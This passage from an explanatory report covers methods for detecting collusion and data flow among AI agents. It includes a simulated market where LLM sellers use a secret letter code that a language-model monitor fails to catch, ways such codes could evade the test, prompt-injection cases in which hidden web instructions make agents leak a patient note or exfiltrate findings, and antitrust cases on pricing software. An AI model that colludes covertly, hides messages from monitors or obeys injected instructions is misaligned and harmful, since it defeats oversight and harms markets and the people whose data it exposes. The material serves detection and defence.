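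Influence is harder to establish. If A's ceiling is 52 euros a box and B reads it and bids 53, B might have bid 53 anyway. Wang and colleagues write that a log can record that an agent produced a message, but never that the outcome would have differed without it. Investigators therefore usually compare B with an agent that has the same model, instructions and public information but never saw the ceiling. Because a model's replies vary, they need several from each agent. If the uninformed agent's bids are around 47, the ceiling probably mattered. If they are also 53, both agents may have been following a public price.

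### The partner-outsider test

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to secret codes. "Positive listening" is an existing term for a change in one agent's behaviour caused by another agent's message. If a message contains a code, the partner who knows the code should react to the message's exact wording, while an outsider in the partner's position should react only to its meaning.

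The test uses a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers trade for ten rounds, called hours. Each seller can send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. All the agents run on DeepSeek v4-flash. A script writes the messages of one seller, called the speaker. These messages are short remarks about the market, and each remark has two versions with the same meaning, one starting with S and the other with L.

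Denamganaï ran ten markets under each of five conditions:

- **No collusion.** No seller has instructions to collude.
- **Joint reward.** The speaker and one other seller, the partner, earn a bonus that depends on their combined profit, but the speaker's messages stay neutral.
- **Stated intention.** The pair has the joint reward, and the speaker also announces in plain words what it will do with its price.
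- **Secret code.** The pair has the joint reward and a private rule that S means "hold your price" and L means "lower it".
- **Code and stated intention.** The speaker uses the code and also announces an intention, which agrees with the letter in some hours and contradicts it in others.

After trading had finished, Denamganaï replayed the partner's recorded prompt for 40 turns in each condition, first with the speaker's original message and then with a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The outsider, a fresh copy of the same model, received the same prompt without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes, though for the main results it was given the partner's previous price. Each agent replied five times to each version, and each reply counted as lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price.

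The score measures how far the paraphrase shifted the replies, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete change. Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to "Stock is moving slowly". After the paraphrase "Few boxes are selling", it holds in two replies and lowers in three. Three fifths of the replies have changed, so the distance is 0.6. Some of that change may be random, so Denamganaï subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the same unchanged message. If that second distance is 0.1, the partner scores 0.5. The final result is the partner's score minus the outsider's.

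| Condition | Partner minus outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor that read all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 of 10 |
| Stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 of 10 |
| Secret code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) where they agreed, 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) where they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

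The result is clearly above zero wherever there was a code and close to zero everywhere else. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the outsider's behaviour shifted slightly with the meaning, so the outsider was not simply ignoring the messages. The shift was 0.052 on the same scale, with an interval that only just excludes zero (0.003 to 0.104).

For comparison, Denamganaï had another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages and judge whether each market contained collusion. When it read only the speaker's messages, it answered "no" for all 50 markets. This was unavoidable for the plain code, since the script produced the same kinds of message whether or not the code was used. When the model read every seller's messages, it flagged more markets without collusion than markets with the secret code alone, and it never named the colluding pair.

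However, the nine flags in the first row are not clearly mistakes. "No collusion" means only that nobody had told the sellers to collude. The sellers without a script still talked openly about price floors, which would probably concern a competition authority. The comparison shows that the monitor could not pick out the code, but it is a poor measure of how often such monitors raise false alarms.

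The partner-outsider test has limits, most of which Denamganaï describes. It cannot detect collusion through shared incentives, as the joint-reward markets show, and it is not meant to catch open agreements. It also misses codes that depend on a message's meaning, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. For example, a remark about the weather might mean "hold" and one about transport might mean "lower". A convention the model learned in training would also be hard to detect, because the outsider runs on the same model and might follow the same convention. An outsider from a different vendor could help, but Denamganaï has not tried one.

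The test changes only the latest message, so it can miss a code spread over several messages. Colluding agents that expected the test could authenticate their messages and ignore any altered version. A positive result shows that the agents used a private channel, but this could be harmless shorthand.

So far the evidence covers one market, one model and a code that the agents were told to use. It shows that the test can detect a partner that follows such a code, but not whether agents would invent one. The test requires the agents' recorded prompts and continued access to their model. An organisation that governs all the agents may have both, but the operator of a market shared by several organisations usually will not.

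### Provenance systems and where lineage breaks

Several systems now build provenance graphs for agents automatically. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C provenance standard so that agents, their model calls and their tools appear in the same graph as the other steps of a workflow. Someone investigating a wrong figure in a report can then query all the steps that led to it, including those by different agents. But the graph contains only what the software recorded, and data can pass through agents in ways that ordinary logs do not capture.

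A search for exact text fails when an agent paraphrases the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's language and include it in a memo. The memo then contains the patient's details but no sentence from the note. The paper's program, NeuroTaint, first looks for a planted marker and then for shared stretches of text. If it finds neither, it compares the meaning of the two documents, first as a whole and then passage by passage, since a comparison of whole documents can miss a short note in a long page. Similar meaning is weaker evidence than a marker, because two agents that read the same news will write similar notes.

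An operator trying to avoid markers can have a second program rewrite everything before the agent sees it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues developed markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs that information to do its task, so removing it also makes the agent less useful.

Data can influence an action without appearing in it. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address instead of running the next step of its task. To catch this, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if a neutral placeholder had replaced the search result. This takes less computation than replaying the agent many times, as the partner-outsider test does, but the judgement is a prediction, and the same model supplies the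 confidence figure.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It found about 187 of the 200 flows and raised about 16 false alarms, based on its reported precision of 0.921 and recall of 0.935. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a route exists between source and action. The same team built NeuroTaint and the scenarios, and labelled each scenario by what it was designed to produce, which may differ from what the agent did in a particular run. The scenarios also cover only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance, and comparatively little work on lineage between agents.

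Memory breaks a trace when an agent stores data in one session and uses it in another. An agent might store a confidential sales forecast on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday, in a new session whose log starts with a lookup that seems harmless. NeuroTaint saves a label with the stored note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each memory entry and keeps a weighted graph of which earlier entries influenced it. Its protection applies only to chains in which every link stays above a set weight, so one real but weak influence can break the lineage.

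Some data stores have no log, or none that anyone thinks to check, as with the message board that agents used in the Hugging Face incident. A marker planted in one agent's data may still turn up in another's, which shows that data passed between them but not by what route.

Shared training data can make two agents' information match even when neither passed it to the other. Both may quote the same glove price because their models learned it from the same trade magazine, and no log of their actions will contain the source. To check for this, an investigator can ask a fresh copy of the same model for the price, without giving it access to either agent's files. If the copy gives the same price, the match is weak evidence that one agent told the other.

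## Common sponsor and data flow compared

Suppose purchasing agents A and B raise their bids for gloves in the same minute. They may have the same sponsor or different ones, and an investigator may or may not find data that passed between them.

| Sponsor and data flow | Example | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same sponsor, data flow found | One health authority runs both agents. A writes its stock level to a shared file, and B reads the file before bidding. | The agents were in contact, and B may have adjusted its bid to A's stock. The authority probably allowed this. |
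| Same sponsor, no data flow found | A hospital group runs both agents for clinics in different cities, and neither can open the other's files. | The group could have told both agents to raise their bids. Only their instructions can show whether it did. |
| Different sponsors, data flow found | A's private price ceiling turns up in the session of B, which works for a rival hospital. | Information reached B from A. The hospitals may have agreed to share it, A may have leaked it, or B may have taken it. |
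| Different sponsors, no data flow found | Two unconnected hospitals run the agents, and a glove factory has just announced its closure. | The news or chance may explain the bids. The agents may also have watched each other's bids or used a channel that nobody logged. |

### What each finding leaves open

A common sponsor had the opportunity to direct both agents. It may also have had a motive, since a hospital group that pays for A and B loses money when they bid against each other. But large operators run many agents that don't work together. If an operator had 10,000 agents in teams of five, they would form about 50 million pairs, of which only 20,000 would be on the same team. A random pair would have about one chance in 2,500 of working together, even though every pair has the same sponsor.

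If A and B each received the plan directly from their sponsor, a search for paths between the two agents will find nothing. The investigator also has to trace each agent's instructions back to whoever wrote them.

A data flow can be just as ambiguous. If A and B both open the glove factory's public notice, a provenance graph connects them through that page. But the data came from the factory, not from either agent, so the page is a common cause. If A added something to the page and B read it, the page would be a means of communication. So the investigator needs to know who wrote the data as well as who read it.

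An agent's use of another's private data is better evidence of contact, but it doesn't prove a joint aim. Suppose B obtains A's ceiling of 52 euros a box, and a comparison with uninformed agents shows that knowing the ceiling changed B's bid. If B bids 53, it outbids A for the gloves, which looks like spying. If B bids low and lets A win, and A does the same for B the next day, the two are probably taking turns. The data flow is the same in both cases, and only the pattern of wins distinguishes them.

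### Competitors that buy the same software

US courts have faced a similar problem with software that recommends prices to competing companies. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests on the Las Vegas Strip sued several hotel operators and Cendyn, which licensed pricing software to all of them. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, used a hotel's prices and occupancy to recommend room prices at least once a day. According to the guests, Cendyn's marketing claimed that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

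According to the full opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw), the hotels adopted the software at different times over about a decade, starting with Caesars in late 2004. Each hotel gave Cendyn non-public data, but the guests did not claim that Cendyn used one hotel's data in another's recommendations. A companion program did collect competitors' public prices.

Cendyn supplied the software to every hotel, but each copy worked for the hotel that licensed it, so Cendyn was not a common sponsor in this report's sense. The case therefore resembles the last row of the table, where the sponsors differ and no private data passes between them.

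The guests made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. They first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors forms the rim. The trial court found that the complaint contained too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests abandoned their appeal on this point. They also claimed that the separate software licences, taken together, had raised prices. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim on 15 August 2025.

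The court treated the hotels' separate decisions to buy the software as parallel conduct, meaning that competitors independently made the same business decision. Parallel conduct alone does not violate Section 1, even if each company knows what the others are doing and takes it into account. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from the same firm that their guests like to sleep late, and all might start charging for a later check-out, but they would still have every reason to compete.

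US courts ask for additional evidence, called plus factors, before they infer an agreement from parallel conduct. Plus factors are signs that the companies' behaviour would make little sense unless they had agreed. In the glove market, one such sign would be a hospital that stops bidding whenever a particular rival needs gloves, even though it has money to spend and is about to run out itself.

The judges in *Gibson* said their analysis might have changed if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among its customers. It would also have been different if the hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations, even if each hotel remained free to reject a price. In an earlier case, the same court had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that circulated a price list. The dealers were free to depart from the list, but they had agreed to use it as their starting point.

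US competition agencies have taken a broader view of what counts as an agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can be enough without any direct agreement among competitors. Signing up with the same software provider could be such conduct. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI) asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices and make collusion easier.

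The US Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal on 20 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but the refusal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the conduct the guests alleged would break the law if it occurred. No trial examined how the hotels chose the software or set their prices.

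### Competitors whose data a vendor pools

The US government's case against RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to landlords, involves the data flow that was missing from *Gibson*. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage non-public data on applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and that two RealPage products used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

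The government also made allegations that bear on a joint aim. It alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software, and that RealPage built in rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. It also alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. If true, these allegations would make an innocent explanation much less likely than the pooled data alone would.

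RealPage and the government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent. Any non-public data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. It must let landlords reject recommended prices, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

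The RealPage settlement also restricts more than data flows. When a property has too little history of its own, RealPage can use an artificial demand curve that it creates without non-public data, but competing properties with different owners cannot use the same curve. Two landlords with the same curve could set similar rents without receiving anything from each other, so this term removes a common cause.

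In comments on the settlement, AAI (2026) asked how its limits on data would prevent coordination if RealPage could still recommend rents above the market level. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the court did not establish that pooled data had made the landlords coordinate.

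Another proposed settlement shows that whether a data flow counts as internal can depend on who owns the properties. Willow Bridge, one of the six property managers that the government added to the case, manages more than 240,000 homes for many owners. The terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed on 6 July, bar its software from pooling data from different owners, even when all of them are Willow Bridge's clients. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) allows data to pass between two properties if the same person owns or controls both, directly or indirectly. An investigator who grouped the properties by manager would see one organisation sharing data internally, while the government sees competitors gaining access to each other's data.

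Renters brought a separate case in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved settlements on 15 October 2026. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the settlements cover 41 property companies, which deny breaking the law, and that the case against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues. These settlements also do not establish whether the landlords colluded.

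### Whether to start with sponsors or with data

Sponsorship arguably should come first because a sponsor can be held responsible for the harm. An agent can't pay a fine, and its operator can replace it with a near copy. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a developer who responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", which is 1% different and has a clean reputation. The sponsor stays the same when an agent is replaced, and one order to the sponsor can stop all its agents.

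Starting with sponsors also helps when agents use a hidden channel, such as the secret code in Denamganaï's simulated markets. If five agents with the same sponsor keep helping each other win, an investigator who waits to trace a message between them may never act.

However, being responsible for several agents is different from having coordinated them. A sponsor may have to answer for five agents that made five separate mistakes. An order to suspend all of a sponsor's agents could stop thousands that had no part in the harm. Hidden channels are a weak reason to single out agents with a common sponsor, because agents with different sponsors can use them too. An investigator can also look for influence without first finding the channel. Idowu and colleagues suggest isolating some of the agents, or replaying events with part of the communication removed, to see whether the pattern persists.

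The argument for starting with data flow is that independent parties can collude. A cartel consists of separate companies, so a search for common sponsors would put each member in its own group. In the RealPage case, it would have separated the landlords that the government accused of sharing data. Common ownership is also so widespread that it is weak evidence that any particular pair of agents is coordinating. Tracing the data flow can also lead to a narrower remedy, as when RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current data but kept selling its software.

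But agents may reach a collusive result without private data. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs independently learned, without explicit communication, to charge more than they would in a competitive market. Cutting off private data would therefore have made no difference. In busy shared workspaces, by contrast, data paths are so common that they can't single anyone out.

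It makes sense to check for a common sponsor first, since account records are often easier to get than complete logs and the sponsor may hold the logs. But if one agent demonstrably received data from another and changed its behaviour as a result, that should count as stronger evidence that the two coordinated than a common sponsor alone. A common sponsor's instructions to the agents can be equally strong evidence.

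### Where the comparison with cartels fails

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents.

| Measure | Example among companies | Proposed version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from public contracts | Lower scores, loss of tools or exclusion from the market |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to break with the group and report its logs |
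| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with audits at random times |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Agents that act without seeing each other's current bids, and a mix of different models |
| Governance | Signed statements that a company prepared its bid alone | Records of each agent's model, training and instructions, with overseers who don't run the agents |

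The paper is conceptual and does not test the full set of proposals, but it cites experiments on some of them. In a simulated market studied by Chica and colleagues, a penalty for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion between pricing programs, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

Leniency is harder to apply to agents. A company can confess because its managers know what they agreed to. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to keep prices high without any internal state that corresponds to knowing about collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. A sponsor can still hand over its agents' logs in return for immunity, but it may not know about the collusion either.

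What counts as an independent decision also becomes less clear. The court in *Gibson* could treat each hotel's choice of software as independent. Five hospitals may choose the same AI model for separate reasons, but the five copies will then tend to bid alike. Idowu and colleagues add that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what competitive behaviour should look like, which leaves an investigator without a sound null model.

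Section 1 is also a poor test for an investigator of agents to adopt. It concerns agreements, which take at least two parties. If one hospital directs forty agents to place fake bids, the agents act in concert, but the hospital has no second party to agree with. A company also does not break Section 1 merely by watching its rivals' prices and following them. Agents that do the same may still be acting in concert, so a ruling that nobody broke the law does not show that the agents acted independently.

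The hotels in *Gibson* did not have to accept Cendyn's prices. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a company restrains trade when it independently gives a third party binding power over its prices. An agent that places bids without anyone's approval may be closer to that situation than to the one the court decided, although hotels could also set GuestRev to upload its prices automatically.

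## Coincidence in timing and in the resources used

An investigator without account records or data logs can often still see when each agent acted and which services it contacted. Matches in timing or resources may suggest that agents are linked, but unconnected agents also match sometimes, so the investigator has to work out how often.

### Counting coincidences in time

Suppose purchasing agents A and B each check glove prices 48 times a day at random times, and an investigator counts a coincidence whenever a check by A and a check by B fall within five seconds of each other. The ten-second window around each of A's checks is 10 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so any one of B's checks has a 10 in 86,400 chance of landing in it. There are 48 × 48 pairs of checks, so the expected number of coincidences is 48 × 48 × 10 / 86,400, or about 0.27 a day.

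The general formula is

n₁ × n₂ × 2w / T

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions by the two agents, w is the longest gap that counts as a coincidence, and T is the length of the record.

The number of coincidences per day roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With an average of 0.27 per day, about 77% of days have none. The probability of six or more in one day is about 4 in 10 million, so an investigator who finds six can nearly rule out random timing.

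Most agents don't act at random times, however. If A and B both run on timers that start them on the hour and the half-hour, each still makes 48 checks a day, but the investigator will now count 48 coincidences a day, even though the agents are unrelated. If someone sets B's timer one minute later, the count drops to zero.

If every operator chose a starting second at random, the formula would give the right average. One pair of half-hourly timers in 180 would match to within five seconds, so the average over all pairs would be 0.27 coincidences a day. But a few pairs would have 48 coincidences a day and many would have none. The chance of seeing six or more would be 1 in 180 instead of 4 in 10 million, and it would be higher in practice because people tend to set timers to round times.

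A shared working day alone makes coincidences more likely. If both agents make their 48 checks at random within the same eight hours, the expected number of coincidences rises to 0.8, and six or more become over 400 times as likely, at about 2 in 10,000.

The width of the window also affects how many coincidences occur by chance. If the agents' clocks may differ by 30 seconds, the investigator has to count gaps of up to 35 seconds to be sure of catching real matches. Chance alone then produces an average of about 1.9 coincidences a day, and six or more on about 1% of days. The investigator should fix the window before looking at the data, because otherwise it is easy to choose the one that makes the agents look most suspicious.

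### Shuffling the record

A shuffling test uses the agents' own habits as the null model. The investigator counts the coincidences in the real record, then rearranges one agent's record to break any link to the other agent while keeping its ordinary rhythm, and counts again. After thousands of rearrangements, the p-value is the share that have at least as many coincidences as the real record. It is the probability of a match at least this strong if the null model is right. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) describe a related test for social media accounts in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They add one to both the number of rearrangements that reach the real count and the total number of rearrangements, so that the p-value is never zero. With that correction, if none of 10,000 rearrangements reaches the real count, the p-value is 1 in 10,001.

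The result depends on what the rearrangement leaves in place.

| Rearrangement | What it preserves | What can still cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Move each of B's checks to a random second within the same hour | B's busy and quiet hours | Timers, and news that reaches both agents at the same moment |
| Compare A's Monday with B's Tuesday, A's Tuesday with B's Wednesday, and so on | Each agent's daily timetable, to the second | News that breaks on one particular day |

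For the two half-hourly timers, the first rearrangement scatters B's checks, so the 48 real coincidences look extraordinary. The second leaves 48 coincidences in every rearranged record, so the investigator correctly finds nothing unusual.

But swapping days can also hide real coordination. If A and B agreed to bid at exactly ten every morning, their bids will still coincide in the shuffled record. Swapping days also doesn't account for the closure of the glove factory, which both agents read about on the same Tuesday. For that, the investigator needs a comparison group, such as purchasing agents that read the same news and have no known connection to A or B.

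### Whether one agent's past predicts another's future

Agents that respond to each other may never act at the same moment. If B follows A by twenty minutes, a five-second window will miss the connection. Lagged measures test whether A's past behaviour helps predict what B does next.

Granger causality, which Rose and colleagues proposed as a stronger test of collusion, compares two forecasts. One predicts B's next bid from B's earlier bids alone, and the other adds A's earlier bids. In its simplest form, the second forecast is

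B's bid now = a × (B's last bid) + b × (A's last bid) + error

and the question is whether b differs from zero by more than chance would explain. B's own past has to be in the forecast because a bidder who raises its bid every hour is easy to predict without looking at anyone else.

Transfer entropy also measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next action, but in bits. It is the uncertainty about B's next action given B's past, minus the uncertainty given both B's past and A's past. Suppose A tosses a fair coin every minute to decide whether to raise its bid, and B copies A one minute later. B's own past gives no clue to its next move, but A's last move determines it, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit. From B to A it is zero. Unlike a simple regression, transfer entropy can pick up irregular patterns, such as B reacting whenever A's bid moves sharply in either direction.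 But it needs more data, because the investigator has to estimate how often each combination of past and future actions occurs.

A's bids can predict B's without influencing them if both agents respond to a common cause, such as a stock notice that B reads a minute after A. An investigator who knows about the notice can add it to the forecasts of B's bids made with and without A's past bids, then check whether A's past bids still improve the forecast. If the investigator doesn't know about the notice, A will still appear to influence B.

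In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied lagged measures to ten agents that could not talk to each other. Each agent guessed a number between 0 and 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know each other's guesses or how many agents there were. If they all responded to "too high" in the same way, the next total would be too low, so they had to find complementary responses.

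Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

The measures tested for synergy, meaning information about the group's future that the agents' guesses contain together but not separately. For example, if the next total is too high whenever exactly one of two agents guesses high, one agent's guess would give an observer no information about the next total, but both guesses together would determine whether it is too high.

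In groups whose agents were prompted to think about the others, the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict how far the group would later be from the target, but this was not so under the other two prompts. One agent reasoned that if others chose 9 or 10, its own 8 would "help cover the lower part safely". An agent that reasons like this is acting in concert, because it adjusts its action to what it expects of the others in pursuit of a shared result. The only information that passes between the agents is the feedback on their total, so a search for messages would have found none. An investigator could not have identified these groups by their results either, because they were not significantly more successful at the game.

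Riedl's robustness checks show that the results depend heavily on the null model. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three size classes instead of two and compared the groups against two baselines. A low p-value counts as evidence of synergy.

| Prompt | p-value after removing a steady trend over time | p-value against simulated agents that only follow the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
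| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona, and think about the others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two baselines give opposite results for all three prompts. Riedl considers the second stricter because the simulated agents react to "too high" and "too low" without taking each other into account. That is a good reason to prefer it, but an investigator who had tried only the first would have accused the wrong groups.

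The measures are also weak when applied to a single group. One tests whether the group's total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, which is no more than a well-calibrated test would pass by chance. Riedl's evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, but someone investigating five purchasing agents has only one group.

### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

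Timing can also show whether an agent is following its own schedule or a person is stepping in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing this way to study Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People could make their agents post whatever they liked, so it was unclear whether the agents were acting on their own when, within days, they appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's 1.5 million claimed agents.

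The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals, which on Moltbook were at least four hours long. Li, of Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly and that a person's prompts would disturb the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a value above 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as under human influence.

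Of 22,020 accounts, 7,807 had posted at least three times, the minimum for the calculation. Using thresholds, Li classified 26.5% of these as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, and left 36.7% undecided. Li then traced six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the manifestos, to the first account that posted about each. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was in the undecided group, and two had posted too little to classify.

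Li concludes that the famous posts were mostly the work of people. This may well be right, but the timing evidence for it is thin. Only four of the six originators could be classified, and four classifiable accounts picked at random would include none from the autonomous group about 29% of the time.

Three posts are also very few for judging a rhythm, because they have only two gaps between them, and two random gaps are often similar in length. If an account posts three times at random moments, its chance of being placed in the autonomous group is between 35% and 50%, depending on which version of the standard deviation the calculation uses.

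Li also presents an outage as independent confirmation. After a security breach took Moltbook offline, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. But an outage makes any account's timing irregular. Li gives the length of this one as 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, six times before a 68-hour gap and six times after it, would score nearly 2 and count as human-influenced. Li's calculation, as the paper describes it, uses all of an account's posts, so the outage may have created part of the pattern that it seems to confirm. Li acknowledges that there was no set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-run against which to check the labels.

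The same study has a clearer case of accounts that appear to belong together. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of all comments on the forum, and nearly all of those with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. Comments from at least two of the four appear on 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were shorter than a minute.

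Li infers that a single operator ran all four accounts with a script. The short gaps between comments make chance a very unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against a common cause, since separate scripts working through the same list of new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. Li could have tested for this by measuring the gaps between comments from other fast accounts on the same posts. Account or payment records would be better evidence of a single operator.

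### Overlap in the resources agents use

To compare which resources agents used, the investigator builds a table with a row for each agent and a column for each resource, such as a website, file or account, and enters how often each agent used each resource. Two agents with similar rows may be linked.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If agents A and B each use 20 of 10,000 web domains at random, the expected number they share is 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04. About 4% of such pairs will have at least one domain in common, and fewer than one pair in 100,000 will have three or more.

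This calculation assumes that all domains are equally popular, but some are far more popular than others. A coding agent that needs a software library usually downloads it from the package server that its installation tool uses by default. If every agent does this, any two agents will use the same server whether or not they coordinate. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the match is not evidence of coordination. The server may still matter for tracing data if agents can write to it, since they can pass messages through a shared cache.

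Investigators therefore give rare resources more weight. A common weight is the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of agents and n is the number that use the resource. Silva and colleagues instead use the logarithm of 1 + N/n. The table shows both weights for an invented population of 1,000 agents.

| Resource | Agents that use it | Weight ln(N/n) | Weight ln(1 + N/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default package server | 1,000 | 0 | 0.7 |
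| National news site | 300 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Regional glove supplier | 20 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Private file-sharing page | 2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The investigator multiplies each count in the table by the resource's weight and then usually compares each pair of agents by cosine similarity. The similarity is 0 if the two agents share no resources and 1 if they use the same resources in the same proportions. The investigator then links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and looks for groups among the linked agents.

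The small difference between the formulas can matter a great deal when agents use a common resource heavily. Suppose A and B each contact the default package server 100 times and visit 19 other sites once each. They share none of these other sites, and ten agents in the population use each one. Their similarity is 0 with the first formula and 0.92 with the second, although they share only a server that everyone uses.

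Silva and colleagues deal with this by comparing each pair's similarity to a null model. In principle, they list every use of an item by an account, then shuffle the items while keeping the accounts fixed. Each account stays as active as before and each item as popular, but who used what is now random. In practice, they approximate the shuffle by drawing items at random from the list, because recalculating the similarities for each shuffle would take too long. Two agents that mostly contact the default server would also be very similar after shuffling, so their similarity of 0.92 would no longer stand out.

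Very active accounts look alike even without a default server. In data from an influence operation in Cuba, Silva and colleagues found that the typical similarity between shuffled accounts rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to over 0.9 for those with 500. Two pairs of accounts in their example both had a similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, which means that most random pairs of accounts as active as the second pair would have been more alike.

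### From social media accounts to agents

These methods come from research on social media, where a single organisation may run hundreds of accounts that pose as ordinary people. Some early methods, such as SynchroTrap (2014) and Debot (2016), looked for accounts that posted in synchrony. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to any trace that accounts leave, including images, hashtag sequences and account names. In one of its cases, 23 Twitter accounts took turns using the same username within five days. Although a name change is unremarkable on its own, a group of accounts is unlikely to pass one name around by coincidence.

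Later work mostly kept the table, the weights and the links, and applied them to more kinds of behaviour. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) covers five kinds, including shared URLs and similar text, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applies the method to video.

Researchers have also tried simple ways of removing chance links. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) ignores any two accounts that share an item only once. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) recommends compound actions, which require accounts to match in more than one way at the same time. For example, if A and B contact each of their 20 domains once a day at random times, the expected number of domains that both contact within five seconds of each other is about 0.000005, compared with 0.04 that both contact at any time that day. This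 advantage disappears if a news story sends everyone to the same page at once.

Such methods vary widely in how well they work. Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of theirs on nine sets of Twitter data in which the platform had already attributed some accounts to influence operations. They measured how often each version ranked a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, where guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored 0.97 for Cuba and 1.0 for an operation in Venezuela, but 0.34 for one of the Iranian operations, where it usually ranked the ordinary accounts as more suspicious. Someone who applies the method to a new group of agents cannot know in advance which of these cases the group will resemble.

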